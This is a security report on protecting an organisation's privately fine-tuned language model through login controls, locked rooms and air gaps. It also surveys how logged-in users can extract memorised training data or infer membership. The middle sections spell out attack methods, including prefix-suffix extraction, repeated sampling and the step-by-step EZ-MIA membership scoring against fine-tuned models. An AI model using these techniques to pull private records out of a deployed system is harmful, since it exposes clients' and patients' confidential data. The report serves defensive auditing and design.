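# Security levels for an organisation's own language models: access control, physical restriction and air-gapped deployment

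## What is being protected, and what are the three levels?

A language model is a program that continues text. A user types a question or an instruction, and the program produces an answer one word-fragment at a time. Many organisations take a general model that another company has built, train it further on their own documents and run it on their own machines. Staff can then ask it for information about designs, contracts or patients that the organisation would never show to an outsider. Such a system needs protection, which can be applied at three levels. The first puts the model behind a login, the second also confines its use to locked rooms, and the third also cuts the whole system off from every outside network.

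### The parts of a privately tuned model

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. RAND, an American policy research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights are kept in one file or a few, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's controls.

Suppose a hypothetical engineering firm of 400 people has downloaded an "open-weight" model, one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to use, and has tuned it on its own design files. The model has 70 billion parameters, which is at the upper end of the usual range. Galois' *Privacy vs Power* gives that range as 20 to 70 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

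Fine-tuning of this kind means further training an existing model on an organisation's own data, and it leaves traces of that data in the weights. The firm has chosen to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, which is cheaper than changing all 70 billion of the model's weights. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model consists largely of matrices, or big tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 131,072, about one five-hundredth as many. Across the firm's whole model, the adapter has about 100 million numbers and takes up about 200 MB.

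That difference in size matters for security because the adapter is the part the firm has to keep secret. Anyone can download the 140 GB base model. Over a line carrying 100 megabits a second, copying the full model takes about three hours, while copying the 200 MB adapter takes 16 seconds.

The firm could also have left its design files out of the training and used retrieval instead. With retrieval, software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the data stay outside the weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, consider this separation of knowledge from weights crucial for systems without a network connection. It is also useful in other systems, because an administrator can delete a document from a store but cannot easily delete it from the weights. Many organisations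 will want to use tuning for house style and vocabulary, and retrieval for facts.

The inference server is the machine and software that hold the weights and answer users' prompts. The other components are a web page or program for typing questions, the document store, and connections to other software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, treats all of these as one system because a flaw in any component can expose the rest.

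### Why firms host a model themselves

The alternative is to rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI. Staff send their prompts to the provider, whose machines send back the answers. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, object that the provider can then see its clients' queries in full. They also point to laws on where data may go, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Local hosting answers the first two objections but does little about prompt injection, since a local model can read a document containing hidden instructions as easily as a rented one can. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue more generally that local deployment removes the outside provider from the data flow but creates an attack surface of its own.

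Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the case of Samsung Electronics, which found in the spring of 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT, and banned such tools. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), the company worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete, and might reach other users. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 65% of respondents to an internal survey saw a security risk in these services.

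Samsung has since changed its mind. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that the company's device division would officially allow all three services from 12 June 2026 to avoid relying solely on in-house models. The decision followed a pilot with 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Later that month, Samsung made a deal for the business version of ChatGPT, as Lee (2026) described in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*. AI News reported that the deal covers every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and the device division worldwide. The Lincoln Laboratory report appeared four months before this reversal. The leak remains a good example of how confidential text escapes through prompts, but it is a weak argument that a company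 must run its own model, because Samsung itself decided to allow external services.

The argument is stronger where regulation restricts the use of outside services. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a model small enough to train and run on a single graphics processor, so a plant can keep the whole process in-house, and offline if necessary. The engineering firm would be in a similar position if its clients' contracts barred it from sharing their drawings with third parties.

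### What there is to steal, and who might try

In security, an asset is anything that a system's rules require it to protect, which is roughly the definition in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). The firm has five such assets.

The model's weights are the obvious thing to protect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target, but recommends protecting every stage from raw data onwards. An attacker may also want to alter the weights. An adapter altered to give wrong load limits could do the firm more harm than a stolen one.

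The private training data exist as the original design files, as cleaned-up copies made for the training run, and as whatever the model has memorised. An organisation can easily guard the original files but forget the copies, which may remain for years on the machine used for training.

Prompts and answers are often more sensitive than the training data because they are more recent. For example, an engineer who wants help with a bid pastes it into the prompt. Samsung lost confidential information this way in 2023, although no one stole a model.

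Logs record who asked what and when. An investigator needs them after a leak, so an intruder may want to alter them. If they include the full text of each exchange, they also contain a second copy of everything confidential that staff have typed, often with less protection than the original.

The last thing to protect is the service's availability. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines availability as timely, reliable access for authorised users. An attacker who floods or wrecks the server steals nothing, but 400 people lose a tool they may depend on. Heavy security can also reduce availability, though less severely.

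As for the people who might attack these things, five types cover most of the ground:

- An outsider has no account and no business in the building. Shirey's examples range from amateur pranksters to organised criminals and hostile governments.
- A thief of credentials starts as an outsider and obtains an employee's password, often by phishing, which means tricking the employee into giving it away. From then on the thief's sessions look like the employee's.
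- An insider has legitimate access and, in the terms of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) (NIST is the US standards agency), uses it in ways that those who granted it did not approve. At the firm this might be an engineer about to join a competitor, or an administrator who can copy the adapter file without ever asking the model a question.
- A visitor with physical access, such as a cleaner, a courier or a repair technician, has no account but can reach an unlocked screen, a USB port or the server's disks.
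- A state agency has money, skill and patience. CISA's entry for an "advanced persistent threat" describes an adversary that combines computer intrusion, physical access and deception, keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defence.

These types overlap. A state agency can bribe an insider or send someone disguised as a repair technician, so a firm that expects a state agency to target it also has to plan for all the other types.

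### Three cumulative levels

The levels are a working classification, not a formal standard, and no auditor issues certificates for them. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What it adds | At the engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control | A local inference server, which users reach over the internal network after password and multi-factor login | Staff with an account use the model from their desks |
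| Physical-restriction | Use only from secured rooms and locked-down machines | Staff go to a badge-controlled room and log in there |
| Air-gapped | No physical connection to any outside network | The room's machines and the server form a network of their own, and people carry data in and out by hand |

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity from at least two different categories. CISA lists them as something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a hardware token; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. The name "access-control level" is narrower than official usage, because CISA's definition of access control covers entry to buildings as well as to computers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies the rule of "least privilege" to both buildings and computers, so that people get only the access they need and only for as long as they need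 it.

Each level has to include the protections of the levels before it, because a new barrier does not replace the earlier ones. If an air-gapped server had no login, anyone who got into the room could use it, and nobody could tell from the logs who had asked a question. If it stood in an open-plan office, any visitor could reach it. For the third level, "outside" includes the firm's own office network, which has an internet connection.

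More separation also changes which attacks deserve the most attention. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide deployments into five regimes, from C0 (connected to the cloud) to C4 (air-gapped), which they too present as their own proposal. At the connected end, theft over the network dominates. At the air-gapped end, they expect the decisive risks to come from software updates, removable media, insiders and covert channels (hidden ways of sending signals out of an isolated machine). They base this on the structure of the systems rather than a count of incidents, but the argument is hard to fault because people and storage devices still cross the boundary.

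RAND's separate scale, SL1 to SL5, grades the protection of weights by the class of attacker it should stop. The two scales overlap at the top level, where the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also requires an air-gapped network.

### What counts as an air gap

Vendors use "air gap" loosely, and a buyer can pay for the third level and receive something closer to the first. Strictly, two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data pass from one to the other "only manually, under human control". NIST's *Glossary* includes this definition, with a warning that its entries are collected from various publications and should not be taken as official. The wording is at least as old as Shirey's glossary, which gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

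The second condition already excludes a working Wi-Fi link, because nobody carries the data by hand. However, a literal reader might argue that Wi-Fi is not a physical connection, and adding the words "or wirelessly" would leave less room for argument. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a participant who suggested this addition in a 2022 discussion among companies that issue and check website certificates.

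A firewall meets neither condition. NIST defines it as a gateway that restricts traffic between networks. The networks are still connected by cable through the device, and software rules determine what passes. One wrong rule, or one flaw in the firewall's own software, can let through traffic that should be blocked.

Data diodes are harder to classify. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass between networks in one direction only, and no change of settings can reverse it. It is much stronger than a firewall, but the two networks are still physically linked and the transfer is automatic, so Feretzakis and Papaspyridis place permanently installed diodes in C3, one level below air-gapped. A diode pointed inwards lets updates enter and stops the adapter from leaving by that route. If the firm points it outwards, intruders cannot send commands in, but anything on the inside can flow out,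 so this direction does not suit a firm whose main worry is theft.

Commercial usage of "air gap" is broader than this. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and says the last two offer less robust security. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes logical air gaps inside a single network, which may consist of encryption and role-based permissions. Those belong to the access-control level in this report. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* counts firewalls and remote-access links that maintain "some connectivity" as an "operational" air gap. Mattermost's *What Is an Air-Gapped Network?* is stricter, and classes networks behind a firewall or a diode as isolated but not air-gapped.

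"Disconnected" clouds are the hardest to assign to a level. Elastic, a software company, sells security tools for an air-gapped version of Google's cloud that runs completely disconnected from the public internet. In May 2024 Slashdot relayed a news report that Microsoft had put a GPT-4 model on a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Both may well be very secure, but an air gap separates two systems, so the term is only informative when both are specified. A cloud with no link to the internet can still have links to a dozen offices, each with its own staff, visitors and equipment. Whether it belongs at the third level depends on whether those offices are inside the boundary, under the same physical and login controls, and whether any machine in them is also connected to a system outside it.

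## What can a logged-in user get out of a model tuned on private data?

A login controls who can query the model, but it does not remove the traces of private data in the weights. An engineer who is allowed to use the model but not to open the file on a client's bid can still type the opening of a letter from that file and see how the model continues it. If the letter was in the training set, the model may reproduce the rest. The same prompt works in a locked room or behind an air gap, although both make it harder to carry the answer away.

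Tuned models are more exposed to this than the general models they start from. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to fine-tuning sets being much smaller and often being used for several training passes, whereas a general model is typically trained on each text once.

### Memorisation and how to test for it

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definition of extractable memorisation. A model has extractably memorised a training text if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce exactly that text.

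Testers can't try every prompt, so they mostly use the prefix-suffix test. They split a document from the training set in two, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the second. For the firm, the prefix might be "For questions about the harbour tender, please call" and the suffix a client's private number.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the result as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, because the tester has the document and most attackers do not. That is fair for strangers but less so for colleagues, who know the firm's templates and standard openings, and some of whom hold earlier drafts. Extra context helps a good deal. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens (word fragments) of context and 65% when given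 450.

A single try can also understate the risk, because chat systems usually pick each token partly at random. If a prompt reveals the secret with probability q on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance and three hundred give 95%. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts how many tries an attacker needs, instead of recording only whether one try succeeds.

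The attacker then has to pick the real text out of many wrong candidates. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, generated 20 candidate endings for each of 1,000 openings and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability. With the best generation method, that choice was exactly right about half the time, and more complex scoring methods added little. The openings came from a benchmark built for extraction attacks, so ordinary documents may well be harder to extract.

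### How often a secret has to appear

The most direct evidence on tuned models is a November 2026 audit, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, among 75,000 other training examples. They tuned four small models with LoRA, gave each model the text that preceded each secret, and took its single most likely answer. The table shows the share of secrets recovered, averaged over three training runs.

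| Model | 1 time | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column uses different secrets, so another test on Gemma 2 used the same 50 secrets at increasing frequencies. None were recovered when each appeared once, 36% were recovered at five appearances, and 90% at ten.

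This table does not give a safe number of repetitions, because the threshold varies. Llama's first leak came at two repetitions in some runs and at five in others. Training settings seem to matter even more. In a second set of experiments, Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model its best accuracy. Gemma 3 then produced 94% of the secrets that appeared ten times, against 1% in the table, and about 30% of those that appeared only once, with wide variation between runs. Most organisations will tune for the best results, so their leak rates may be closer to those in the second set.

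However, the audit made extraction easy in one respect, because its examples trained the model to fill in a missing private field, which is what the attacker later asks for. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary case, in which personal names appear in the input but the model learns to produce something else. One of its tasks was to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when its training steps were about ten times larger.

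Much of the apparent leakage in their tests was guesswork. Prompted with the text before a name and that name's first letter, Llama 3.2 1B produced names from the dataset 9,638 times before tuning and 11,754 times after. The untuned model had presumably never seen these private records, so most of the hits must be common names. The model gave the correct name for the record in question 25 times before tuning and 91 times after, but with only 15 different names in each case.

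The two studies are consistent if leakage depends on whether training rewards the model for producing the secret. Training on the full text of letters rewards it for producing every phone number in them, whereas training on question-and-answer pairs does not if the numbers appear only in the questions.

### Membership inference

A user can sometimes learn private information without getting the model to reproduce any of its training text. Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in the training data. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on records of patients with one disease, where showing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. At the firm, showing that a draft contract was in the training set could reveal a client.

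An attack of this kind scores every candidate text and flags those above a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of training texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. To measure how well the attack works, researchers fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the true-positive rate. Flagging texts at random at that 1% rate would catch 1% of the training texts.

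Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, introduced an attack called EZ-MIA, which needs no training of its own. It works as follows:

1. Run the candidate text through the tuned model and through the public base model, and note the probability that each gives to every actual token.
2. Keep only the positions where the tuned model's top guess is wrong.
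3. At each of these, subtract the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the tuned model's.
4. Add up the increases to get P and the sizes of the decreases to get N. The score is P/N.

The tokens the model guesses wrong indicate whether a text was in the training set, because training raises the probability of the correct token most where that probability was low. For a text outside the training set, these probabilities don't rise as consistently.

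The authors tuned three models on 10,000 news passages and tested them on those and 10,000 others. At a 1% false-positive rate, EZ-MIA detected these shares of the training passages:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

In the paper's headline comparison, the first row, LoRA appears to be a near-complete defence for a model about one five-hundredth the size of the firm's, with detection at 1.5% against 83% without it. With Llama 2 and a different set of news texts, detection under LoRA was 46.7%.

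The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many of the candidate texts were in the training set. Suppose an employee has 10,000 texts, of which 100, or 1%, were used in training. Against the fully tuned GPT-2, the attack correctly flags 83 of the 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so about 46% of its positive results are right. Against the LoRA version, about 1.5% are right, barely more than the 1% expected from picking texts at random. For Llama 2 with LoRA, where the attack detects 17.6% of the training texts, the figure is 15%.

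Those numbers look reassuring because they apply to an attacker who knows almost nothing. If the employee already thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular contract was in the training set, a positive result against Llama 2 with LoRA is right about 95% of the time. A stricter threshold also helps the attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA still detected 98.1% of the training passages of the fully tuned Llama 2. Nine in ten positives would then be right even if only 1% of candidates were in the training set.

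EZ-MIA needs token probabilities and a suitable reference model. The firm's base model is public, so it can serve as the reference. The administrator can withhold the probabilities by limiting users to a chat page that returns only text.

A poor membership result does not prove that training text cannot be extracted. Maricato found that sampling a model's answers did not measurably improve membership detection on average, yet the same sampling recovered the exact email address or phone number from 83 of 500 documents in the general training data of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. In the November audit, one modern membership score was close to chance at predicting which planted secrets would be extracted. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues more generally that lowering one risk need not lower the other. An organisation therefore has to attempt extraction to assess that risk.

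### From small test models to a large one

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the firm's has 70 billion. Larger models leak more of their general training data. Maricato's recovery rate rose from 5.6% of documents at 410 million parameters to 16.6% at 6.9 billion, and *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using an attack that required no knowledge of its training data.

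The effect of model size is less consistent for fine-tuning data. Detection under LoRA rose with size in the table above, but when Ilić and colleagues tuned larger models on medical abstracts, they detected 46.4% of the training texts in an 8-billion-parameter model and only 6.5% in a 14-billion-parameter model. Szep and colleagues found that tuning did not consistently increase the number of names that came out of models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Noor and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently.

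The small-model results show that such leaks happen and which changes reduce them, but not how much the firm's own model leaks. To measure that, the firm has to plant a few hundred invented secrets in its training set and run the prefix-suffix test before letting anyone use the model. Even this test can miss leaks. In experiments for *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning could tie a secret to a special trigger phrase, so that the model revealed the secret when given that phrase but not when given the opening of the record.

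### Defences at training time

**Cleaning the data.** The audit gives a strong reason to remove repeated secrets, but deleting duplicate documents can miss many of them, because a client's number may appear in 50 different letters. Maricato detected no reduction in leaked identifiers in models trained on a deduplicated collection. Replacing the identifiers themselves with placeholders is safer, although software that looks for fixed patterns finds phone numbers much more easily than names.

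The starting model also affects what a user can extract. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), further fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised in earlier training. If the firm builds this year's model on last year's tuned weights, a user may still be able to extract secrets that the firm has since removed from the data.

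Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and had each generate 1,000 texts from an empty prompt. When every training text appeared 20 times, full tuning produced paraphrases of the training data in more than half of the outputs. LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the full model, produced almost none. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA but recovered up to 100% of their secrets. Much of the difference is probably because their attacker already had the words just before the secret. LoRA is a sensible default, but it will not stop a colleague who knows the text leading up to a secret.

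A smaller adapter may slightly reduce memorisation. In *AI Safety*, a thesis on Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA on medical text, Savine (2024) found that memorisation rose with the adapter's rank (the number of columns in its matrix B) and then levelled off.

**Differential privacy.** This is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let T be a training procedure with some randomness in it. T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

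Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one example barely changes which model training produces, so no one can learn much about that example from the model. A smaller ε sets a stricter limit on this change. At ε = 0.1 the example can change the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 5 by a factor of about 148. δ is a small allowance for the limit failing. The standard method limits how far each example can move the weights in a training step (clipping) and then adds random noise.

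Noor and colleagues recovered none of their secrets in 9,600 attempts with ε = 5, even at 50 repetitions. Clipping without noise delayed leaks in some models, but for Gemma 3 it raised recovery at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

The zero is a measured result that the guarantee does not ensure. The guarantee covers one training example, so a number that appears in 50 examples is protected only at the equivalent of ε = 250, which is no protection. To cover the number properly, the firm would have to treat all the examples that contain it as one unit, which requires more noise.

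Accuracy can fall sharply. On a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. Gemma 2 lost 13 percentage points, or 8 with settings chosen for accuracy. A firm might accept a loss of 8 points, but probably not a loss of 30.

Researchers also disagree about how small ε must be. Noor and colleagues saw little difference between values of 3, 5 and 8. Marek, Rossi and colleagues recommend values below 0.1 in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026). They measured the chance that an attack ranks a training text above a text not used in training, where 0.5 is random guessing. For LoRA on data resembling the base model's own training data, that chance was 1.00 without noise, 0.71 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

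Their attacker was stronger because it had trained a comparison model on other data from the same source. When the attacker could compare only against the public base model, ε = 8 was enough to lower the figure to 0.52. Outsiders will rarely have other data from the same source, but an engineer with access to half the design files does, so a firm worried about its own staff should take the stricter advice seriously.

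Using retrieval instead of tuning keeps the design files out of the weights, and the software can check a user's permissions before it fetches anything. But the model can repeat whatever reaches the prompt. Du and colleagues list several attacks, including prompt injection, that extract text from a private store through the chat window. Retrieval therefore protects a document from a user only if the software would refuse to fetch it for them.

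### Copying the model through its answers

A user can also try to copy the model itself. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker sends many prompts, saves the answers and uses them to train a second model that imitates the original's behaviour. Recovering all the weights this way remains impractical for models with billions of parameters, so the attacker gets less than someone who steals the weight files.

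For the firm, this is a slower threat than a leaked phone number, and thousands of systematic questions from one account should stand out in the logs. Limiting queries also helps, but less than it once did. Zhao and colleagues note that early attacks needed millions of queries, while newer ones need far fewer because they choose their prompts more carefully.

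## What do passwords, multi-factor login and a local server protect against?

At the access-control level, a login determines who can send prompts to the model, including the extraction prompts described in the previous section. Other controls on the local server prevent ordinary users from accessing the files that contain the model's weights.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to ask the model about an old bridge design.

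1. The engineer opens the model's web page on an office laptop. The page is reachable only from the internal network, so an outsider on the internet cannot even see the login form. Encryption between the laptop and the server stops other people on the office network from reading the traffic.
2. The page sends the browser to the identity provider, the service that manages the firm's accounts, and the engineer types a password. This stops people without an account, and a limit on wrong guesses stops programs that try one password after another.
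3. The identity provider asks for a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This stops a thief who has only the password.
4. The identity provider gives the browser a session token, a long random string that replaces the login until it expires. The browser sends it with each prompt to a gateway, a program that every request must pass through. The gateway turns away staff who have no permission to use the model, and limits how many prompts one account can send.
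5. The gateway forwards the prompt to the inference server, which accepts connections from nowhere else. An intruder who controls a colleague's laptop therefore cannot skip the login and query the model directly. The server returns only text, so users never handle the weights.
6. The gateway records the account, the time and the size of the exchange on a separate machine. This blocks nothing, but it lets an investigator trace an attack afterwards.

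The identity provider is often a cloud service, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra, even when the model is local. It does not receive the prompts, but anyone who takes over an engineer's account there can log in to the model as that engineer from any machine on the internal network.

### Why a hardware key resists phishing

The second factor is usually a one-time code, a push approval on a phone or a hardware key. All three stop someone who has only a password, but codes and push approvals fail if the attacker tricks the user during login.

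A one-time code typically has six digits and comes from an app or a text message. An attacker is very unlikely to guess it if the identity provider limits attempts. The US government's standard for logins, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), normally allows at most 100 consecutive failures, which gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Phishers can steal a login code along with the password. They send an engineer a link to a copy of the login page, where the engineer types in both. The attacker's server passes them to the real identity provider within seconds, before the code expires, and receives a session token in return. NIST explains that typing a code by hand does not tie it to a particular session, so it also works when an impostor relays it.

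With push approval, the identity provider sends a notification to the engineer's phone and the engineer taps "approve". An attacker who has the password can trigger the same notification, and the engineer may approve it carelessly. Number matching makes this harder because the engineer has to type a number from the login screen into the phone. However, a fake login page can show the number too. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a kit for criminals who phone their victims. The kit lets the caller control what the victim's browser displays, almost in real time, and switch between app codes, text messages and number matching to suit the account.

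Hardware keys follow a standard called FIDO2 (FIDO stands for Fast Identity Online). They work like this:

1. When the engineer registers the key, it creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys for the login page's domain name. The private one stays in the device and the public one goes to the identity provider.
2. At each login, the identity provider sends a random challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which domain it is connected to.
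4. The engineer touches the device, which signs the challenge with the private key for that domain.
5. The identity provider checks the signature against the public key.

A fake page has a different domain name, for which the device has no private key, so the attacker gets no valid signature to relay even if the page fools the engineer. Passkeys use the same method but are often stored on a phone or laptop, and some services copy them between a user's devices.

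Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two attacks on this scheme in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) and still concluded that it largely resists phishing. One attack used a corrupted authenticator that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other altered the victim's browser to trust a false certificate, so that a fake site could pass as the real one. Both require much more than a convincing email. Some smart cards also resist false certificates, because they sign details of the encrypted connection. NIST considers that method more secure than relying on the domain name.

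An easier attack targets the registration of keys. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, September 2026) describes attackers who took over accounts using passkeys as a pretext, set up lasting access through the second factor, and went on to files and email. A month later, Okta reported that attackers were still looking for ways around strong login (Geller, 2026, *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*). The firm should hand out hardware keys in person and then disable codes and push approvals on those accounts. If it leaves them on as a fallback, a caller can talk the engineer into using one.

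### NIST's assurance levels

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of the same guidelines, grades logins from AAL1 to AAL3. These grades cover only the login and do not correspond to this report's three levels of protection.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Must be on offer | Required |
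| New login after | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

A buyer can easily misread AAL2, because a product meets it if it offers a phishing-resistant option, even if every employee uses a password and a typed code. US federal agencies must require their staff to use phishing-resistant login. AAL3 rules out passkeys that sync between devices, because syncing requires an exportable private key.

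The engineering firm could sensibly require AAL2 with hardware keys for everyone who uses the model, and AAL3 for the three or four administrators who can reach the weights. AAL3's stricter time limits would annoy 400 engineers but are a small burden for so few administrators.

### How much multi-factor login helps

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of Microsoft customers' business accounts without multi-factor login and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

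Nobody has a full count of compromised accounts, so the researchers estimated it. Specialists reviewed accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 15,195 compromises without multi-factor login and 1,525 with it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many compromises the reviews had missed. This raised the totals to about 7.1 million without multi-factor login and 59,000 with it.

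Much of the reported reduction comes from that last step. Confirmed cases differ between the two groups by a factor of ten, but the scaled-up estimates differ by a factor of about 120. If the reviews had missed the same proportion of cases in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91%. The study was also observational, and organisations that turn on multi-factor login may be more careful in other ways, which would make the login look more effective than it is.

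In a second sample, which is closer to the firm's problem, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login on which attackers had tried a leaked password. The second factor protected 98.6% of these accounts. It failed in 0.97% of cases with push approval, 0.99% with codes from an app and 1.66% with text messages. The study gives no figure for hardware keys.

Two years later, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still reported that multi-factor login can block over 99% of identity attacks. That figure mainly reflects protection against password guessing, which accounts for more than 97% of such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. A second factor that stopped only guessing would therefore already block more than 97% of identity attacks.

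Extra login checks are less effective against attackers who choose their victims. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which such checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes a phishing campaign against Microsoft 365 logins that may have compromised 48% of the email accounts it targeted, with more than 9,000 potential thefts of sessions. These compromises are unconfirmed, but even half that rate would be far above Microsoft's 1 or 2%. The two rates are compatible because they cover different attacks. Most people who try a leaked password have nothing else, whereas this campaign set out to steal sessions.

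The best evidence for hardware keys is still the way they work. The Black Hat Europe talk *Unmasking Organizations' Security Postures* (2025) drew on two years of phishing attempts that only phishing-resistant login had stopped. It reported that a "notable volume" had passed every earlier filter and fooled the user. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) still ranks phishing-resistant login among the best safeguards. Microsoft and Okta both sell login services, so they have a commercial interest in their advice, but it agrees with Berladskyy and Aßmuth's independent analysis.

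Few organisations have followed it so far. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) found that 70% of users in its customers' workforces used multi-factor login, while the share using phishing-resistant login without a password had risen from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year.

### Programs that log in

Some of the model's users are programs. The firm might have a script that summarises new drawings every night, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. The script runs under a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. It typically proves its identity with an API key, a long random string sent with each request. Anyone who copies the string can do whatever the script can do.

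Help Net Security notes that many organisations' multi-factor login has gaps at these accounts. The strings also tend to end up in configuration files and on developers' laptops. Microsoft (2026) describes malware called "s1ngularity" that used AI command-line tools already installed on victims' machines to search for such secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

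The firm can limit the damage by giving each program its own key, valid for a few weeks, and having the gateway accept it only from the machine where that program runs. The drawing script needs permission to send prompts, but not to read logs or change the model. A client certificate is stronger than an API key because the program proves that it has a private key without sending it. Microsoft recommends that each AI agent, a program in which a model takes actions by itself, have its own identity and a named person responsible for it. Otherwise, a key left over from a finished project may go unnoticed.

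### Segmentation, encryption and logs

**Network segmentation** divides a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. The firm would put the inference server in its own part, where it accepts prompts from the gateway and cannot open connections to the internet. Administrators would reach the server through a separate, closely monitored machine.

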